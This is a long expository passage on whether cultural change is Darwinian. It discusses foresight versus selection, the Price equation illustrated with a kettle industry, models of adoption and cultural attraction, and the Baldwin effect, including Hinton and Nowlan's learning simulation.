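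He next argues that biological evolution also has a kind of foresight, because past selection has in effect prepared organisms for the future. Starving *E. coli* bacteria activate an enzyme that raises their mutation rate, so new forms appear more often when the bacteria most need them. Rats that fall ill associate the illness with tastes and smells more readily than with sights or sounds. Honeybees learning to recognise a flower rely first on its scent, then its colour, then its shape, which runs from the most reliable cue to the least.

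The bacteria are a poor example, because Mesoudi himself says that the extra mutations are no more likely to be helpful than harmful, so the variation is still blind. The rats and bees are better examples, since their guesses about what made them ill, or which flower has nectar, are better than chance. They show that a blind process can produce creatures with some foresight, but not how much selection remains to be done once such creatures, or people, start using that foresight.

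So the main weight falls on his third argument, that human foresight is worse than critics suppose. Mesoudi gives several kinds of evidence:

- *Accidents.* Simonton's list of things that people invented or discovered by luck includes X-rays, penicillin, photography, dynamite and Velcro.
- *Unforeseen uses.* Thomas Edison intended his phonograph mainly for office dictation and opposed its use for music.
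- *Rules of thumb.* A study of Edison's notebooks found a few habits, such as pursuing several lines at once and reusing parts, that made success more likely without telling him what would succeed.
- *Errors of judgement.* People underestimate how long their own tasks will take. They also often prefer a small reward now to a larger one later, yet reverse the preference when both rewards are put off by the same extra delay.
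- *Copying.* People frequently imitate the majority or a prestigious person instead of working out a solution.

These examples vary in strength. The reversal of preferences shows that people value the future inconsistently, not that they predict it badly. An engineer who always finishes late may still design excellent lids. Accidental discoveries are ambiguous evidence because somebody has to notice them. Alexander Fleming was not looking for penicillin, but Kronfeldner argues that prior knowledge made him more likely to see that it was useful. His discovery counts as directed variation if noticing was part of having the idea, and as selection of a blind variation if noticing was part of judging it. Edison's mistake about the phonograph seems to be the strongest example for Mesoudi, since customers, not Edison, decided what the machine was for.

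Mesoudi admits that researchers may pick historical cases that suit their argument, and he makes the same complaint about his opponents. He suggests compiling a systematic collection of inventions and simulating agents with different degrees of foresight, from none to perfect, to see which produce change like that in the historical record. Without such work, lists of lucky inventions can show that foresight sometimes fails, but not how often.

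He finds "mental time travel", the ability to imagine future situations that have no precedent, the hardest type of foresight to answer. Biological evolution can't do this, and on current evidence no animal other than humans can either. He replies that it must be difficult, because it involves predicting other people's reactions, one's own reactions to them, and so on. Memory, which seems to use the same mental machinery, is also full of errors. This argument is reasonable but indirect, because it gives grounds to expect mistakes without measuring them.

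Finally, Mesoudi argues that if foresight made culture non-Darwinian, methods borrowed from evolutionary biology shouldn't work on it, yet researchers use them productively. This argument proves less than it seems to, because some of these methods don't depend on how changes arise. A family tree of languages requires only that later languages descend from earlier ones with changes. One could likewise draw a good family tree of kettles even if designers had planned every change with full foresight.

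### What survives of the analogy with mutation

Kronfeldner divides the replies to the critics into three arguments that foresight is compatible with a Darwinian account, and she finds a flaw in each. In her view, Mesoudi's case combines two of these arguments, though he applies them to cultures and she is mostly concerned with individual scientists.

She uses the term "selectionist compatibility" for the argument that guided guesses can be wrong, so people still have to sort good ones from bad. She accepts this argument but thinks it trivialises the original thesis. Everyone agrees that scientists make errors, and that fact doesn't explain how they come up with ideas.

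Bias compatibility is the argument that biological variation, like cultural variation, is biased by past selection, so the two do not really differ. The philosophers Edward Stein and Peter Lipton compared a scientist's prior knowledge to a half-evolved wing, which makes some later changes possible and others very unlikely. Kronfeldner replies that this leaves out the link between having ideas and judging them. August Kekulé's knowledge of chemistry helped him to think of a ring structure for benzene and then to assess it. The trees that determine which giraffes get enough to eat do not influence which giraffe mutations arise. Kekulé's knowledge made a good answer more likely, whereas a half-evolved wing only limits which changes can come next.

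The third argument, hidden chaos compatibility, is that the mind combines ideas blindly and unconsciously, and only the promising combinations reach consciousness. The mathematician Henri Poincaré suggested this in 1908 without claiming to have evidence, and Simonton developed it. If it were true, sudden insights would presumably become more likely the longer a person set a problem aside. Colleen Seifert and colleagues found that the length of the break made no difference by itself. Insight became considerably more likely only when people had got stuck on the problem and then met a chance clue during the break. In support of the argument, Simonton has shown that a scientist's proportion of successful papers stays about the same throughout a career, even though knowledge accumulates. Kronfeldner answers that many different mental processes, averaged over many people and circumstances, could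 produce the same pattern.

Her criticism is persuasive about individual creativity. But compatibility with selectionism is not trivial when the question is about an industry. It is a truism that designers sometimes err, but the claim that they err so often that customers' choices account for 50 of the 60 pence could be false. That calculation depends on the average quality of the lids firms offer and on how customers choose among them. Whether the designers formed their ideas blindly makes no difference to it.

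### Gabora's case against selection

The psychologist Liane Gabora thinks that cultural evolution is real but that natural selection is the wrong framework for it. *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution* (Gabora 2011) starts from the problem that Darwin solved. Offspring don't inherit the changes their parents acquire during life, so biologists need a theory of populations to explain how change builds up. Culture doesn't pose this problem, because people pass on their improvements. Gabora argues that acquired changes can accumulate far faster than inherited ones, and so swamp any effect of selection unless something regularly discards them.

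She attributes the difference to the way organisms reproduce. Genes are both instructions for building a body and a text that cells can copy without carrying out those instructions. Offspring receive only this text, which doesn't record what has happened to the parent's body. Ideas have no such code. A village plan, for example, guides people in building a village but doesn't produce more village plans.

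Gabora also argues that variation must be close enough to random for natural selection to apply. If variation is systematically biased, "what is giving rise to change over time is the nature of these biases", not selection. In culture, she says, people generate a few possibilities intelligently instead of many by chance.

Part of this disagreement is about definitions again, since Lewontin's conditions don't require codes or randomness. Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, to whom Gabora was replying, also hold that selective forces need variation but not random variation. Gabora's point about bias is more substantial. It is that *to the extent that* variation is biased, the bias explains the change. This fits the lid example, in which the bias explained 50 pence and left 10 pence unexplained. But Gabora gives no measurements to show that the unexplained part is usually small.

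She raises a further problem that should worry defenders of selection. Biologists can count an organism's offspring, but it's unclear what the offspring of an idea are. She describes a Scrabble-inspired couch with a ledge-shaped seat and letter-shaped pillows, and asks whether it descends from furniture or from the game. The fitness of the *Mona Lisa* might be the number of prints, admirers or people who have tried to smile like her. Firms are easier to assess than paintings, because one can count their sales and see when they close. But their designs and routines may have as many parents as the couch, so the problem returns whenever somebody claims that a routine, rather than a firm, is being selected.

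### Accounts that use both

In 2021, Mesoudi argued that cultural variation is directed in various ways and that researchers should pay more attention to the different sources of that direction. He rejected both the view of many scholars that directed variation rules out cultural evolution and the view of some of his own colleagues that cultural variation is blind and only selection gives it direction. This is a change of emphasis from his earlier paper, which aimed mainly to show how little foresight guides culture. The later position seems more useful because it turns a dispute about principle into questions about particular cases.

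Tukanoan people in Amazonia turn poisonous varieties of manioc, a root crop, into a bread called casabe by a long procedure that includes a two-day wait before cooking. Researchers often cite manioc processing as proof that a culture can perfect a technique by faithful copying, without anyone understanding it. The philosopher Tim Lewens argues in *Cultural selection* that too much emphasis on blind copying makes it impossible to explain how effective techniques began. The explanation must also include people's own agency and judicious learning, as well as a widespread taste for fermented food, which would lead cooks to let the dough stand whether or not they knew about the poison. That taste gives variation a direction without requiring foresight about the poison.

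Lewens concludes that selection is relevant to cultural adaptation but not necessary for it. He finds a precedent in Darwin's account of morality in *The Descent of Man*. Darwin used natural selection to explain why people care for their children and their tribe, but he explained the extension of sympathy to all nations by reasoning, language and experience, and did not try to describe these as selection.

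### Where intentions come from

Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why We Need a Generalized Darwinism*, would say that Darwin's explanation is still unfinished at that point. They hold that intentions have causes, as they also argued against the Lamarckian label, and that a complete theory must explain them. The economist John Commons held that institutions evolve by artificial selection, as pigeons do under a breeder. Hodgson and Knudsen give him the same reply, that the breeder's preferences also have a history to explain.

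It isn't obvious what tracing intentions back to their origins adds to the explanation of a particular change. Penrose could have agreed that every intention has a cause. The kettle designers wanted a looser lid because customers had complained, and tracing the managers' desire for profit back to human evolution would not help explain the lid. An intention can also have a cause without having been selected. A manager may want to expand because a business school taught her to, and explaining why business schools teach that might or might not involve selection.

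A Darwinian account still adds something when intentions differ. Suppose that two kettle makers each have half the market and both have perfect foresight. The managers of one want to grow as fast as they can, and they achieve 10% a year. The managers of the other want a quiet life and choose 2%. Both plans succeed. After ten years the ambitious firm makes 68% of the kettles, and after twenty years 82%. Foresight explains what each firm did, but only the difference in growth explains why most kettles now come from a firm with ambitious managers, an outcome that neither firm need have planned. Selection among intentions would continue even if the quiet firm's managers saw this coming, unless they minded enough to change their aims, in which case learning would explain part of the result.

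## How can learning be told apart from selection?

When kettle maker A outgrew its rival B, the average kettle became 15 pence cheaper, and when B then copied A's method, the average fell by another 85 pence. The two effects were easy to separate because one came after the other. In most industries they happen in the same years, as better firms grow while others catch up. In 1970 George Price, a chemist who had moved into evolutionary theory, published an equation that separates them.

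### The Price equation

Let z be a number that describes a firm's practice, such as the share of its lids that it presses warm. Let w be the firm's growth factor, which is next year's output divided by this year's. E stands for the average over the industry, counting each firm in proportion to its output. A bar over a letter means the same thing, so w̄ is the growth factor of the whole industry. The equation then takes four steps:

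1. A firm that makes a share q of this year's kettles makes a share qw/w̄ of next year's. If it grows by 20% while the industry grows by 10%, its share rises by a factor of 1.2/1.1.
2. The firm may also change its practice by some amount Δz during the year, so next year's practice is z + Δz.
3. To get next year's average, multiply each firm's new practice by its new share and add up the results. This comes to E(wz)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄.
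4. Subtract this year's average, z̄. The part without Δz becomes (E(wz) − w̄z̄)/w̄, and E(wz) − w̄z̄ is the definition of the covariance of w and z, which is positive if firms with high z tend to grow faster.

The change in the average is therefore

Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Okasha and Otsuka, in *The Price equation and the causal analysis of evolutionary change*, write the Price equation for genes as Δz̄ = Cov(w,z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄. For firms, the first term, selection, is the change that the same growth rates would have produced if no firm had altered its practice. The second term is the change within firms, which covers what they learn and forget. It gives more weight to firms that grow, because they produce more of next year's output.

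A firm that closes has w = 0, so whatever it learned in its last year gets no weight. New firms are harder to handle because they have no counterpart in the earlier population, and *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives the equation by assigning every later member of the population to exactly one earlier member. An economist must either add a separate term for new firms or treat a start-up as the offspring of the firm its founders left.

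Price meant "selection" to cover more than reproduction. In one of his examples, which Lewens discusses, a shopper keeps some apples from a batch and throws the rest away. The apples don't reproduce, but the average apple changes because of which ones the shopper keeps. The survival and growth of firms count as selection in this looser sense.

### A year in the kettle industry

Suppose that some firms in an industry together make 500,000 kettles a year, press every lid cold (z = 0) and don't grow (w = 1). The rest together make another 500,000, press every lid warm (z = 1) and grow by a fifth (w = 1.2). The industry's growth factor is 1.1, E(wz) is 0.6 and w̄z̄ is 0.55, so the covariance is 0.05 and the selection term is 0.05/1.1, or 0.045. Counting kettles gives the same answer, since the share with warm-pressed lids rises from 50% to 54.5% (600,000 of 1,100,000) the next year.

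If the cold-pressing firms also press a tenth of their lids warm, they close a tenth of the gap, and the within-firm term is 0.5 × 1 × 0.1/1.1, or another 0.045. Learning and selection then contribute equally. If they close half the gap instead, learning contributes 0.227, which is five sixths of the year's improvement.

Learning also reduces what selection adds in the following year. Suppose growth depends on practice in the same way in both years, with w = 1 + 0.2z. If no firm had learned anything, selection would have added about 0.045 again. Because the weaker firms have closed half the gap, it adds only about 0.011. Price showed that the covariance equals the variance of z multiplied by the slope of the line that best fits growth against practice. The slope is 0.2 in both years, but halving the gap cuts the variance to about a quarter, from 0.25 to 0.06. An economist who saw only the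 second year might conclude that competition hardly rewards warm pressing, although the reward is the same as before.

Changes within firms can also undo selection. If the cold-pressing firms learn nothing and the growing firms get careless and press only nine tenths of their lids warm, the within-firm term is −0.055. The industry then presses a smaller share of its lids warm than a year earlier, even though the better firms have outgrown the others.

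### What counts as learning

The Price equation is an identity, so it holds for any industry but cannot by itself predict what will happen next year. Calculating the figure for the second year required an extra assumption about how growth depends on practice. Van Veelen and colleagues compare the equation to a footballer's statement that his team will win "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that this is exactly what someone new to football needs to know. The equation defines selection but does not identify what caused it.

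The within-firm term includes every change inside firms, whatever its cause. If z is profit per kettle, and a rise in the price of steel costs every firm 50 pence a kettle, the term is −50 pence even though no firm has lost any skill. In *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, Mesoudi (2020) credits the biologist Franjo Weissing with the more general point that the term also includes effects such as environmental change, unless selection is very weak and does not depend on how common a trait is.

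The split between learning and selection also depends on the unit of analysis. The firm with the stiff lid gained 40 pence a kettle from its redesign, of which 10 pence came from testing. If the unit is the firm, all 40 pence is change within it, but if the unit is the lid design, the 10 pence from testing counts as selection among the drawings.

Copying between firms makes learning even harder to tell apart from selection. Suppose the cold-pressing firms switched a tenth of their lids to warm pressing by imitating the warm-pressing firms. An economist who follows firms will count this as learning, and will attribute 0.045 of the year's change to selection and 0.045 to learning. A student of culture may instead follow the practice, and count the 50,000 newly warm lids as descendants of the lids from firms that were already pressing warm. Those firms' 500,000 lids then have 650,000 descendants,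 and the other 500,000 have 450,000. The growth factors become 1.3 and 0.9, the covariance becomes 0.1, and the selection term becomes 0.091, which is the entire change. Both analyses use the same data and differ only in which firms they treat as the parents of those 50,000 lids.

As with Gabora's couch, it is sometimes unclear what the parents are. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle 2020) describes two researchers who improve a theory by commenting on each other's drafts. Each influences the other, so neither is the parent. Lewens imagines that Outgoing Oswald shows off a bad gadget, and that onlookers decide they can do better and build something much like a good gadget that Shy Simon had already made unnoticed. If Oswald is the parent, the equation gives strong selection for the features of a gadget that nobody liked, offset by a large change away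 from them. If Simon is the parent because the new gadgets resemble his, he has many descendants but has influenced nobody. But records usually identify the same factory from one year to the next, so economists have been able to measure both terms in real industries.

### Reading adoption curves

Researchers often know only how many people had adopted a practice in each year, and have tried to infer from this how it spread. Boyd and Richerson's *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), a founding work in the mathematical study of culture, models learning as guided variation, in which people learn a practice from others without preferring any particular teacher, improve it by their own effort and pass on the improved form. It models selection as biased copying, in which people prefer to copy some practices or some people but don't improve what they copy.

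Let p be the share of people who have the better of two practices. In a simple version of guided variation, p rises each year by a(1 − p), where a is the chance that somebody without the practice works it out. Biased copying raises p by bp(1 − p), where b is the strength of the preference. The additional p is there because people can't copy a practice until they meet somebody who has it. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, adoption runs as follows:

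| Year | Guided variation | Biased copying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 11% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 42% | 7% |
| 10 | 65% | 41% |
| 15 | 80% | 92% |

Guided variation spreads a practice fastest at the start and slows as fewer people are left to learn it. Biased copying is slow while the practice is rare, fastest when about half the population has it, and slow again at the end, so its curve is S-shaped. If nobody has the practice in year 0, guided variation still brings it to a tenth of the population in year 1, but copying never starts because selection, unlike individual learning, needs existing variety.

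Most published adoption curves for new technologies are S-shaped, and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in 2001 that biased copying must therefore be the usual way innovations spread. Mesoudi considers this inference unreliable, because individual learning also produces S-shaped curves if people differ in how strongly they tend towards the new practice. For example, if every kettle maker changed to warm pressing on its own, but only when its old press wore out, and most presses were about the same age, a few would wear out early, most in the middle and a few after many years. Adoption would then be S-shaped even though no firm had copied another.

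Biased copying can also look like guided variation if the records start late. In the table's example, a researcher whose records began in year 11 would see yearly gains of about 12, 11, 9 and 6 percentage points. *Cultural evolution: A review of theoretical challenges* (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2024) summarises a different objection to Henrich's model, made by Lewens. Henrich contrasts "social" with "environmental" learning, but defines environmental learning to include what people learn by interacting with their social surroundings. The categories overlap, so a model of environmental learning could produce an S-shaped curve too.

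The size of the population may be a better clue. In Mesoudi's simulations, selection works faster in larger populations because they contain more variety, while individual learning goes at the same pace in a population of any size. Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, give a formula for how much numbers can matter. Everybody tries to copy the most skilled person, and the typical copy is worse than the original by an amount α. Copies also vary, with a spread of β, so a few are better than the original through luck or misunderstanding. If there are N learners, average skill changes in each round by

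−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

With α = 4 and β = 1, a group of ten kettle makers loses 1.1 points of skill a round, a group of a hundred gains 1.2, and a group of about 31 breaks even. A larger β helps because when learners' mistakes vary more, someone is more likely to make a lucky one, and everybody copies that person in the next round.

Mesoudi suggests treating an effect of population size as a sign of selection. Some studies find that larger populations have more complex technology, but a study of folk tales found no such effect. Henrich used the formula to explain why Tasmanians lost many of their tools over 8,000 years, but other researchers have challenged both that explanation and the general link between population and technology. Population size would also be hard to use as a sign of selection among firms, since industries with many firms usually differ in other ways from industries with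 few.

### When people reshape what they copy

Guided variation assumes that people improve what they have learned. The anthropologist and cognitive scientist Dan Sperber makes the broader claim that people reshape nearly everything they learn, and that practices remain recognisable because people reshape them in similar ways. Lewens gives the example of somebody who wants to make a cake like a friend's. She will probably work out how to make it from her own knowledge of baking rather than copy the friend's actions one by one, and if the two have similar tastes and training, their cakes will turn out alike. Sperber uses the term "cultural attractors" for the forms that such reconstructions tend towards. The term only describes this pattern. To explain it, we need to identify what makes the reconstructions tend towards those forms, which could be a feature of every human mind, a local habit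 or the properties of a material such as flour.

An attractor need not be useful. Many societies used bloodletting as a treatment, although it doesn't work and can cause infections. Mesoudi describes experiments in which people remembered stories about bloodletting better than equivalent stories about other therapies, and sometimes turned stories about accidental cuts into stories about bloodletting. This is systematic change without directed variation. Recruits at a kettle plant might likewise remember 37 degrees as 40 because 40 is a rounder number. A large within-firm term therefore doesn't prove that firms understand which changes would help them.

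Nettle used simulated songs to show how little we can infer from the history of an average. Simple songs are easier to learn than complicated ones. In each of three simulations, a population of 1,000 singers replaced itself 20 times, and each new singer learned from five earlier singers.

- In one simulation, learners preferred singers with simple songs and reproduced what they heard without bias.
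- In another, learners picked singers at random, but forgot details and filled the gaps with something more predictable.
- In the last, learners preferred singers with *complicated* songs, who had more prestige, but again simplified what they heard.

Songs became simpler along almost the same curve in all three cases, although selection caused all of the change in one, was absent from another, and favored more complex songs in the third. Distinguishing these cases requires a record of who learned from whom, which can be used to calculate both terms of the Price equation.

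Experimenters can sometimes separate the processes by preventing one of them. In a transmission chain, each participant reads the previous participant's version of a story and writes it down from memory for the next. Everybody has exactly one successor, so the covariance is zero and any consistent change must come from reshaping. Other researchers have let the public choose among computer-generated tunes, so that listeners could select tunes but not alter them. Both designs have produced patterns common in human music. Nettle thinks the many striking results from chains suggest that reshaping explains much of culture. Mesoudi replies that a chain can't detect selection, however important selection may be elsewhere. The chains show that reshaping could have produced a pattern, but they don't show that it did.

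Historical records occasionally allow a more direct test. The sound holes of violins and their ancestors changed from circles in the tenth century to the modern f-shape in the eighteenth, and became much better at carrying sound. Mesoudi cites an analysis that found the changes in each generation were small enough to be accidents of carving. Makers apparently copied the instruments that sounded better. In the early nineteenth century, Félix Savart and François Chanot used scientific principles to design violins of new shapes, but these sounded worse. Blind variation seems plausible here because the effect of a hole's shape on sound is so hard to guess. Small steps alone don't prove it, since a cautious maker trying to improve the sound would also take them.

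Mesoudi concludes that selection probably matters most where good solutions are hard to work out, as in complex technology, and that reshaping matters most where they come easily to mind, as in folk medicine. He doesn't think finding the same practice in many places is enough to identify reshaping. In another of his simulations, when reshaping was the only force, separate groups all settled on one intuitive practice. With selection alone, they developed different and better practices, but adding a little migration made them all settle on the best one. If kettle makers in ten countries all use the same lid, their designers may have had the same idea independently, or the lid may have spread from one country. Evidence of earlier, worse lids and of contact between the countries would point to selection.

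Some defenders of attraction, such as Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber (2014) in *How Darwinian is cultural evolution?*, treat selection as one of several forms that attraction can take. Lewens objects that "attraction" would then mean anything that makes a practice more common. He would use the word only for whatever makes people likely to produce some variants rather than others, and "selection" for whatever makes some people more influential than others. The narrower usage is better for telling learning from selection, because the broader one gives both the same name.

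### When weak selection decides

Henrich and Boyd showed that even when people strongly reshape the practices they learn and only slightly prefer to copy some people over others, reshaping doesn't necessarily determine the outcome. Sperber and others had concluded from the same assumptions that it does.

One of Henrich and Boyd's illustrations comes from farming in Illinois, where most sharecropping contracts split the crop either equally or two to one in the landowner's favor. The contracts hardly vary within a community, even though the quality of the land does. Henrich and Boyd suppose that simple ratios act as attractors because they are easier to remember than, say, 1.38 to 3.13.

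In the model, each person has an idea of the fair contract, x, which runs from 0 (equal shares) to 1 (two to one). A learner observes another person and infers their x, but shifts it towards 0 if it is below a boundary and towards 1 if it is above. In the simulation, the boundary was 0.6 and the shift was half the distance to 0 or 1. There was also selection, because people with higher x were up to 5% more likely to be copied, perhaps because two-to-one contracts made them more successful. The simulation started with 200 people whose ideas were spread evenly between 0 and 1.

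The attractors act quickly. After five rounds, an idea is only about 3% as far from its attractor as it was at the start. Roughly 40% of people end up near 1 and 60% near 0 because of which side of the boundary they began on. From then on the attractors have little effect, since nearly everybody is already at one of them. The weak preference still raises the ratio of two-to-one people to equal-shares people by 5% in each round. The two-to-one group takes a little over 50 rounds to grow from 40% to 90%, and eventually it includes everyone. Stronger attraction makes the model behave more like standard selection between two discrete variants.

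The result depends on three conditions. Attraction must be much stronger than selection, or people won't gather at two distinct points. There must be more than one attractor, because with only one, everybody ends up there no matter whom they prefer to copy. The population must also be large enough for the preference to outweigh chance. In the simulations, shrinking the population, weakening the preference or moving the boundary closer to 1 made it more likely that everybody would end up at 0.

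In *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, Claidière and Sperber (2007) argue that Henrich and Boyd's result also depends on attraction being deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's model, an idea below the boundary always moves towards 0 and one above it towards 1, so nobody who has arrived at one attractor ever reshapes the idea into the other. Sperber had meant only that people are more likely to move towards an attractor. Claidière and Sperber argue that in that case both attraction and selection affect the final outcome.

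Even rare copying mistakes can change the outcome in the sharecropping example. Suppose one person in a hundred who copies a two-to-one contract remembers it as equal shares, and nobody makes the opposite mistake. Two-to-one contracts then stop spreading at about 79%. If five in a hundred make the mistake, the contract dies out, because the mistakes remove slightly more people in each round than the 5% preference adds. For a kettle maker with many plants, the equivalent comparison is between how often warm-pressing plants drift back to cold pressing and how much faster they grow than cold-pressing plants.

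## Does learning speed selection up or slow it down?

When the weaker kettle makers closed half the gap with their rivals in one year, selection had smaller differences to act on the next year, because firms keep what they learn. Animals mostly don't pass learned behaviour to their offspring genetically. A thrush that learns to smash snails on a stone doesn't change the genes in its eggs. Its learning can still affect which genes become common, because a well-fed thrush raises more chicks. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after the American psychologist James Mark Baldwin: individual learning influences which inherited traits selection favours.

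### Baldwin's new factor

Baldwin (1896), in *A New Factor in Evolution*, asked how evolution could seem to follow the habits that animals acquire if habits are not inherited. He imagined creatures that grip with the thumb on the same side as the fingers. Under pressure, some discover how to grip with the thumb opposite the fingers. If the new grip is useful enough, only the young that can learn it survive, along with whatever inborn variations made it easier to learn. Further variations in the same direction may build up over many generations, until the young grip this way by instinct.

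In Lamarckian inheritance, the parents' practice would change what their offspring inherited, whereas in Baldwin's account it only keeps alive the creatures whose genes already happened to suit the new grip. Baldwin thought inheriting acquired habits would be a handicap for a child, because it would set the nervous system in fixed forms and leave less of it free to learn.

*Review of "A New Factor in Evolution" by James Mark Baldwin* objected that if the capacity to adapt is inborn, this is natural selection acting on chance variations. The objection is right about the mechanism, but learning could still make natural selection faster or slower, and Baldwin's paper gives reasons to expect either. Learning makes a half-formed ability useful, which gives selection something to favour. It also prevents the "incidence of natural selection", a phrase Baldwin took from the psychologist Conwy Lloyd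 Morgan. Creatures that can learn a grip get by without the instinct for it, so the instinct might never evolve.

### Twenty genes and a thousand guesses

In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) used a simulation to show for the first time how large the effect could be. Each organism had a neural network with 20 possible connections and benefited only if all 20 were right.

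One gene controls each connection, and each gene comes in three versions. Version 1 makes the connection, version 0 leaves it out, and version ? installs a switch that the organism can set during its life. Suppose the right network has every connection in place. An organism with even one 0 can never get it right. An organism with only 1s and ?s has up to 1,000 guesses, setting all its switches at random each time, and it stops if it hits on the right combination. Its fitness, which determines its chance of becoming a parent, is

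1 + 19 × (1,000 − g)/1,000

where g is the number of guesses it used. An organism born with all 20 connections right scores 20, and one that never finds them scores 1. Each child takes its genes up to a random point from one parent and the rest from the other. It inherits the ?s but not the settings that its parents discovered.

The simulation starts with 1,000 organisms. On average, half of their genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0. Only about three of the thousand have no 0s, since 0.75 to the power of 20 is about 0.3%. A typical one of these has 13 switches, which can be set in 8,192 ways, so it has roughly one chance in nine of success. Once an organism does succeed, the rewards for replacing its switches with 1s are large at first and then almost vanish:

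| Switches | Average fitness | Gain from replacing one ? with a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2.1 | 49% |
| 10 | 7.9 | 48% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 19.96 | 0.2% |

In well under 50 generations, the 0s had almost disappeared and the 1s had become common. But many ?s remained, because selection for the last few genes is too weak to matter much. As the table's last two rows show, an organism with one switch needs two guesses on average, so being born with the right connection helps it very little.

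In Hinton and Nowlan's simulations, populations without learning never solved the problem. Without switches, an organism scores 1 unless all 20 genes are right, and the chance of that in a random organism is about one in a million. They also thought a correct organism would leave, on average, fewer than one correct child, because mating would break up the combination. They concluded that a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as producing a new organism.

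### How much of this is an illusion?

In *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (2014), the biologists Mauro Santos and Eörs Szathmáry and the physicist José Fontanari reran the version without learning. They started with half of the genes correct and, like Hinton and Nowlan, used 1,000 organisms. The correct combination took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs.

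They explain this by calculating how many correct children a correct organism should have. When it mates with a random organism, the child is correct about one time in 19, mostly when the join between the two sets of genes falls near the end. But a correct organism has a fitness of 20, so it mates about 20 times as often as the others. It should therefore have slightly more than one correct child on average, or about two in a large population because it can be either parent, so the hard part is finding the correct combination the first time.

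A larger population of non-learners finds the correct combination sooner. With about 10,000 organisms, the combination almost always took over, and with 100,000 it did so in 28 generations on average, about as long as learners needed. But 1,000 learners with 1,000 guesses each make up to a million guesses in a generation, so Santos and colleagues put the value of one extra organism at about ten guesses. This doesn't seem to weaken Hinton and Nowlan's argument much, because a guess usually takes much less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce an organism, just as making a trial lid takes much less than a tenth of the resources needed to set up a kettle company.

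A bigger problem for them is that the simulation's numbers were so convenient. Learners started with an average of ten switches, which have 1,024 possible settings, about the number of guesses allowed. With 30 genes and still only 1,000 guesses, even learners would need more than 1,000 generations. Learning greatly speeds up a search if it can nearly complete the search by itself.

For learning to help, the search also has to be hard. Hinton and Nowlan accepted that the effect is of little interest to anyone who thinks evolution usually has a smooth slope to climb. *The Evolution of Sex through the Baldwin Effect* (2016) tested this on simulated landscapes in which the value of one gene depends to varying degrees on other genes. Where the genes were independent, learning gave no benefit after 50,000 generations, and a lot of learning did harm. As the genes came to depend more on one another,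 a wider range of amounts of learning helped.

### When learning hides differences

Suppose two thrushes differ in their inborn skill with snails, and the more skilled one would raise twice as many chicks if neither could learn. If practice takes little effort and both become expert within a week, they raise almost the same number, so selection barely favours the more skilled one. Giles Mayley called this the hiding effect. The last rows of Hinton and Nowlan's table show the same effect. An organism with 19 correct connections scores 1 without learning and 19.96 with it, while an organism with 20 scores 20 either way.

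When learning is slow or dangerous, it again exposes the difference between birds that have the right instinct and birds that must learn. If a thrush needs a month to learn to open snails and is injured several times, a bird with the instinct has a real advantage. Mayley (1996) accordingly studied the disadvantages of learning as a condition for learned behaviour to become inborn. *How to Shift Bias* similarly separates the two parts of Baldwin's proposal. Learning lets partly successful genes survive, and its disadvantages then favour replacing it with instinct.

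Later modellers found that learning and other forms of plasticity (the ability to change during life) slow evolution about as readily as they speed it up. *Phenotypic Plasticity and Selection*, a review, reports that plasticity slowed evolution towards the best form in most of the biologist Lauren Ancel's simulations, because plasticity with little fitness penalty protects inferior organisms from elimination.

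### The condition

Paenke, Sendhoff and Kawecki (2007) argue in *Influence of plasticity and learning on evolution under directional selection* that learning speeds selection when it widens the *relative* differences in fitness between inherited types, and slows it when it narrows them. Other researchers had modelled both outcomes, but without a general prediction of when each would occur.

The ratio matters because of how shares change. If type B has twice the fitness of type A, the ratio of Bs to As doubles every generation, whether the fitnesses are 1 and 2 or 50 and 100. Let f be a type's fitness without learning and F its fitness with learning. Learning speeds the spread of B if

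F(B)/F(A) > f(B)/f(A)

which is the same as saying that B gains a larger proportion from learning than A does.

If types A and B have fitnesses of 1 and 2 and learning raises A's to 1.5, the ratio of B's fitness to A's falls from 2 to 1.33. B then needs about 32 generations to go from 1% of the population to 99%, up from about 13 without learning. Learning can also speed selection up. If both types have a fitness of 1, selection doesn't change their shares, but if learning raises B's fitness to 5, B goes from 1% to 99% in about six generations.

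Learning can slow selection even when everyone gains the same amount. If it adds 2 to both fitnesses in the first example, they become 3 and 4, and the ratio again falls to 1.33. If it doubles both, the ratio and the speed of selection stay the same.

Whether learning speeds up or slows down selection depends on the shape of the fitness curve. Suppose fitness follows a bell curve, exp(−x²/2), where x is the distance from the best beak length. A bird that is 2 units off is 12 times as fit as a bird that is 3 units off. If both can make up one unit by learning, they are in effect 1 and 2 units off, and the first is only 4.5 times as fit. On a curve like this, learning reduces the relative differences in fitness. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes an earlier model in which plasticity slowed evolution on a bell curve but could speed it up on a curve with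 steeper sides. Hinton and Nowlan's landscape is the extreme case, completely flat except for one spike. Without learning, an organism with 19 1s and a ? is no fitter than one with 19 1s and a 0, but with learning it is 20 times as fit.

The evidence from living things is thin. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, reports that an experiment on fruit flies gave the first direct evidence that learning can speed genetic change in some circumstances and slow it in others. Santos and colleagues say that nobody has convincingly shown the whole of Baldwin's sequence in nature. Dark-eyed juncos, for example, seem to have colonised coastal California partly because they could adjust their breeding season, but nobody has shown that the new season then became inborn. The two claims are compatible because the fly experiment only had to show a change in the speed of genetic change, not the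 whole sequence.

Learning may also change which design evolves. *How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) simulated populations in an environment that changed in a regular cycle. Populations that could learn evolved towards a generalist design instead of the one that evolved without learning, but only for certain combinations of how fast the organisms learned and how often the environment changed.

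### Programs that inherit what they learn

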